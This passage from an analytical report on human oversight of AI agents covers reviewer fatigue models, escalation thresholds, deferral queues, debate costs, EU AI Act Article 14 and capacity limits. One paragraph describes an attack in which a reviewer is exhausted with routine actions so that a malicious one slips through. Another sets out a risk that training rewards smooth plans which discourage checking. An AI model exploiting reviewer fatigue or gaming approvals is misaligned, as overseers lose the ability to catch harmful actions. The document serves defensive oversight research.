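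Reading only the end of each transcript would save time but often miss the cause of a problem. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examines 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The error typically occurred 18% of the way through a run, and the failure became visible after another two thirds of the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the transcript had contradicted the error before the failure, but the agents rarely acted on it. A monitor that pointed readers to such contradictions could save them a lot of time. Claude annotated these runs, so the exact percentages depend on its judgment.

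### When the reviewer tires

The budget counts the bad transcripts that reach a reader, but readers don't recognize all of them. The reliability of Turan's simulated reviewer follows this formula:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the number of reviews so far, C is the reviewer's capacity, and r(ℓ) is the chance of stopping a dangerous action. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer stops every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews. The chance of stopping one falls to one half by the 50th review and is one fifth from the 65th onward.

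Turan applied this to 125 actions by coding agents, 83 of them dangerous. An automated check scored the risk of each action and escalated those above a threshold. Turan then varied the threshold to find the safest setting:

| Reviewer's capacity | Actions escalated at the safest setting | Dangerous actions that got through at that setting | Dangerous actions that got through when all were escalated |
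|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At a capacity of 25, escalating everything let through about 12 more dangerous actions than escalating 64%. The extra reviews included low-risk actions, which used up attention the reviewer needed for dangerous ones later.

This is a simulation, and Turan acknowledges that the shape of the result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire. The actions were also unusually difficult and mostly dangerous. Turan alone decided which ones counted as dangerous, and reasonable people could disagree. When a language model played three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, the cautious one called 45 of the actions safe and the pragmatic one 87.

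Anthropic's tests with paid testers can be roughly compared with Turan's formula. The testers' catch rate after 50 or more prompts was less than a third of their early rate, so the steep decline in the formula is plausible. But the formula also assumes a perfect catch rate at the start, which is far-fetched because the testers blocked only about 17% of dangerous commands even when fresh.

If reviewers do tire like this, an attacker could deliberately exhaust them with many routine actions and hide a malicious one among them. In Turan's simulation, a check that escalated 88% of routine actions let the malicious one through 40% of the time after 50 routine actions. A check that escalated only 26% kept the reviewer fresh for about 100 routine actions.

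Fatigue of this kind should matter more for quick decisions than for slow ones. Under Turan's formula, a developer with a capacity of 25 who answered 200 prompts in a day would have an average catch rate of 38%. Someone with the same capacity who spent 15 minutes on each transcript could read only 32 in eight hours, and would average 98%. Reading a transcript is surely more tiring than answering a prompt, but even with a capacity of 10 the average would be 84%. The lab in the example could therefore spread its 50 transcripts over two or three days and lose little to fatigue.

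### Choosing which cases to defer

Computer scientists study a closely related problem called learning to defer, in which a system decides whether to answer a question itself or pass it to a human expert. Many methods treat the expert as always available. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, add a queue. Their system should defer an answer when:

Cost of an error × chance that the answer is wrong > cost of deferring it

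The penalty for deferring a question includes the expert's time and the delay to later questions, so it changes with the backlog. Suppose the penalty is 100 for an error and 10 for deferring when the queue is empty. The system should then defer any answer with more than a 10% chance of being wrong. If a long queue raises the penalty for deferring to 40, that threshold rises to 40%. A fixed threshold would either leave experts underused on quiet days or overload them on busy ones.

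The system also has to learn how reliable its answers are, but it gets feedback only on the ones it defers to experts. If it overestimates its accuracy on some kind of question, it stops deferring those questions and never discovers the mistake. Saketos and colleagues address this by assuming that accuracy is near the low end of what the evidence allows until experts have checked enough answers. A company that reviews only its AI's least confident outputs has the same problem, because it can't find out whether the confident ones have become less reliable.

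Saketos and colleagues assume that experts are always right. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) instead simulates experts who warm up, reach a peak and then tire. Its system tracks how many cases it has sent to the expert and can keep a difficult one if the expert is probably too tired to help. On four sets of images, it was more accurate than earlier methods that sent people the same share of cases. However, it has no queue, and actual oversight has to cope with both backlogs and fatigue. Neither study tested real reviewers.

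An organisation may also need people to answer quickly. *SARC* (2026), a proposed design for controlling AI agents, uses a standard formula for the average wait when requests arrive at random:

Average wait = chance of having to wait ÷ (requests the team can handle per hour − requests arriving per hour)

With a single reviewer, the chance that a request must wait equals the share of time the reviewer is busy. A reviewer who takes three minutes per request on average can handle 20 an hour. If 10 requests arrive each hour, the average wait is three minutes. At 18 an hour it is 27 minutes, at 19 it is 57 minutes, and at 20 the queue grows without limit. Reviewers who must respond quickly therefore need a lot of idle time, which a company trying to cut costs may mistake for waste. *SARC* requires the system to deny an action if nobody can review it while it is still reversible.

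### Ratings, approvals and debates

The same arithmetic can show whether people could supply enough judgment for common oversight schemes. In one scheme, people provide every rating used in training. Suppose a model attempts one million tasks 16 times each and people compare the attempts in pairs. The eight million comparisons, at seven minutes each, would take about 930,000 hours, or roughly 500 people working full-time for a year. A company that can recruit 50,000 contractors could staff this.

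The same ratings for professional work would take 14.5 million hours and cost about $690 million, at GDPval's 109 minutes and $86 per comparison. A large lab might be able to afford that for one training run, but it would be a poor use of experts who agree with each other only 71% of the time. They would be more useful writing rubrics and checking automated graders.

Using every human judgment in training can also make later oversight harder. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a possible feedback loop. A tired user approves a plan because it reads smoothly, and the developer treats the approval as evidence of good work. Training then rewards confident, easily skimmed plans, which encourage the next user to check even less. The paper presents this as a risk and does not measure it. A developer could reduce the risk by comparing approvals with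 seeded tests before training on them.

The evidence is clearest against asking people to approve every action. Anthropic's testers blocked fewer than one dangerous command in seven, and many users avoid the prompts altogether. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which targeted escalation improved detection by about 15% over blanket oversight, at a 1% false-alarm rate. Approval still makes sense for a few serious decisions, such as high-stakes changes to live infrastructure, which Anthropic recommends users review themselves.

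Human-judged debate can save time only when reading the material directly would take much longer. Suppose the lab in the earlier example held an 11-minute debate about each of its 1,089 flagged transcripts, and the judges were right about 70% of the bad transcripts and 70% of the harmless ones. The debate length and accuracy are close to those in Rahman and colleagues' study, although judging claims about COVID-19 is a very different task.

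The debates would take about 200 hours. Judges would correctly identify 63 of the 90 bad transcripts, miss the other 27, and wrongly judge about 300 harmless ones to be bad. Reading those 363 transcripts would take another 91 hours, for a total of about 291 hours, more than the 272 needed to read every flagged transcript directly. But if each transcript took 90 minutes to audit, the debates would cut the total from about 1,630 hours to 740. Debate might also be worthwhile when reviewers couldn't judge the material without help.

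### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act's human-oversight duty does not apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, it will apply from December 2, 2027 to high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. The EU postponed the rules through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published in July 2026.

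The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice anomalies, "remain aware" of automation bias, interpret and override the system's output, and stop the system. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, but the article sets no minimum catch rate, minimum time per decision or maximum load per person.

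Awareness is a weak defence against automation bias, since Parasuraman and Manzey found that neither training nor instructions prevent it. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* concludes that the law's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Context includes how many cases a reviewer gets and whether an employer penalises delays. The organisation using the system largely controls these, and a provider can't fix them with an on-screen warning.

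The same system could therefore have effective oversight in one organisation and almost none in another. If one person oversees 10,000 automated decisions in an eight-hour day, each decision gets less than three seconds on average. A regulator would learn much more by asking for the number of decisions per overseer and the results of seeded tests than by asking whether the system has an overseer. The word "effectively" in the article arguably leaves room for such questions.

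Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from features such as their faces, requiring at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. If each wrongly confirms 20% of false matches and their errors are independent, only 4% get through. If the same lookalike faces fool both reviewers, as many as 20% get through. Separate checks should at least stop one reviewer from following the other, as could happen in Swedish double reading.

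The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. Someone can lose their freedom because of a false match in these areas, so the exception may remove the extra check where it would be most valuable.

### Automating routine checks

Letting software handle routine decisions so that people can attend to the rest has the strongest experimental support of the approaches considered here. Anthropic's classifier stopped far more dangerous commands than the testers did, and AI-supported screening found more cancers with 44% fewer readings. Automated checks also take little effort to repeat and aren't affected by fatigue.

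The case is weaker for work where nobody knows the right answer. A lab that automated the review of its transcripts might not notice for a long time that it was missing more misbehaviour. Human checks of random samples and seeded tests would help. Both take a fairly predictable number of hours, which doesn't have to grow with the number of transcripts.

Automation can also shift the demand for human attention instead of reducing it. Anthropic reports that business users of auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests. The most active developers may have been the quickest to adopt it, so auto mode may not have caused the whole difference. But if a team's pull requests rise by 25% and its reviewers' hours stay the same, the average time available for each one falls by 20%. A company that measures only the time its developers save on prompts would miss this extra demand on reviewers.

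Some routine decisions don't need a person even as a last resort. Anthropic's classifier is designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, even if the user asks. Users who want to take such an action must leave auto mode or run the command themselves. This protects against a tired user who would click "approve", but it somewhat inconveniences users with legitimate requests.

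### Redesigning systems around the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues argue that oversight "degrades the overseer": people who spend their time supervising AI lose the vigilance and skill that supervision requires. They think developers should treat the overseer's needs as being as important as the agent's abilities. Their proposals include:

- asking reviewers to record their own view before they see the AI's recommendation
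- grouping related actions so that a reviewer can judge them together
- asking what assumption an approval depends on
- planting known errors, and using missed ones to trigger a break, a rotation or retraining
- having staff regularly do the underlying work without AI
- separating the person who approves the work from the person who benefits from it.

The evidence for these proposals varies. Short breaks reduced the vigilance decrement in the laboratory, and planted targets improved the detection of similar targets. Recchia and colleagues' study gives some support to asking for an independent view first, though only ten people in it worked without AI. But training people to monitor their own attention may achieve little if it works no better than earlier attempts to prevent automation bias.

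Some proposals could measure the wrong thing. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while approval rates stay the same. But a reviewer might get faster through practice, or keep a page open longer to look diligent. They acknowledge this problem and the risk that employers will use the data to judge staff. Planted errors are harder to game because the reviewer has to find them.

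The claim that oversight degrades the overseer is also stronger than the evidence. The studies of endoscopists and radiologists don't settle whether using AI erodes people's skills. Mitchell and colleagues also cite reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but writing an essay is very different from reviewing an agent's actions. It is still reasonable to guard against loss of skill, especially among staff who will have to take over in an emergency.

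Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections, one of which is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorize as they happen. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents improve. In the silent-defect experiment, experienced users had low catch rates and experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, which supports some caution about how well people will adapt.

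Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with the objection that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, but they point out that tired people may not read explanations and that a persuasive one can increase misplaced trust. Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiments support this, since reviewers did better with evidence alone than with the AI's explanation and verdict.

The final objection is that training will make AI so reliable that people no longer need to watch it. Mitchell and colleagues consider this speculative and note that current laws and safety policies still depend on oversight. Their reply is strongest for today's systems. If AI became much more reliable, bad actions would be rarer and people would probably get even worse at spotting them, so the remaining oversight would need to work differently.

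Redesign also takes up users' time. Adding a 30-second question to every prompt would take 100 minutes a day for a developer who sees 200 prompts, but only five minutes if automation has reduced the prompts to ten. Such careful review is therefore practical mainly after software has removed most routine decisions. Even then, users may resist it. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people dislike systems designed to make them rely on AI less.

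### Deploying only what people can supervise

A company can also reduce the work until its reviewers can keep up. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends comparing how many known problems reviewers catch under their normal load with how many a review with enough time and resources catches. If the gap is large, the company has good reason to slow its agents down. The guidance also calls for reviewers to have the authority to stop an agent, withdraw its access to tools and reverse its actions, since noticing a problem is of little use if they can't act on it.

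How much work people can supervise depends heavily on what counts as supervision. Suppose the lab in the earlier example has ten reviewers who each read for 30 hours a week, enough for 1,200 transcripts:

| Rule | Transcripts the agents may produce each week |
|---|---|
| A person reads every transcript | 1,200 |
| A person reads every flag, with 1% false alarms | About 110,000 |
| A person reads every flag, with 0.1% false alarms | About 630,000 |

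A better monitor can raise the limit far more than hiring can. But the lab could also raise it by making the monitor less sensitive, which would look like progress unless someone measured how much it missed. So a credible limit has to include a minimum catch rate as well as a maximum queue.

The main objection to limits is that they prevent useful work, most of which would have been harmless. They also put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors don't adopt them. Limits are easier to justify when a mistake would be severe or irreversible, or when nobody knows how much the monitor misses. Anthropic's freeze on its training environments and OpenAI's pause in training showed that temporary limits are already practical.

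When outsiders create the review load, as on open-source projects, an organisation can't reduce it by running fewer agents. Naito proposes putting a price on review capacity, so that people who submit work bear some of the cost of checking it. This could discourage careless submissions without anyone having to judge their content first. It might also deter newcomers with good ideas but little money, so the design of the price would matter a great deal.

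Companies can limit what agents can do as well as how much they do. Foster recommends enforcing important rules through a small, trusted mechanism outside the agent, such as a permission system or a spending cap. If an agent doesn't have permission to delete a database, nobody needs to review its deletion commands. Such limits can't prevent every harm, because an agent that is allowed to edit code can still write a bad function. But they remove whole classes of decisions from the reviewer's queue, and they work equally well when the reviewer is tired.
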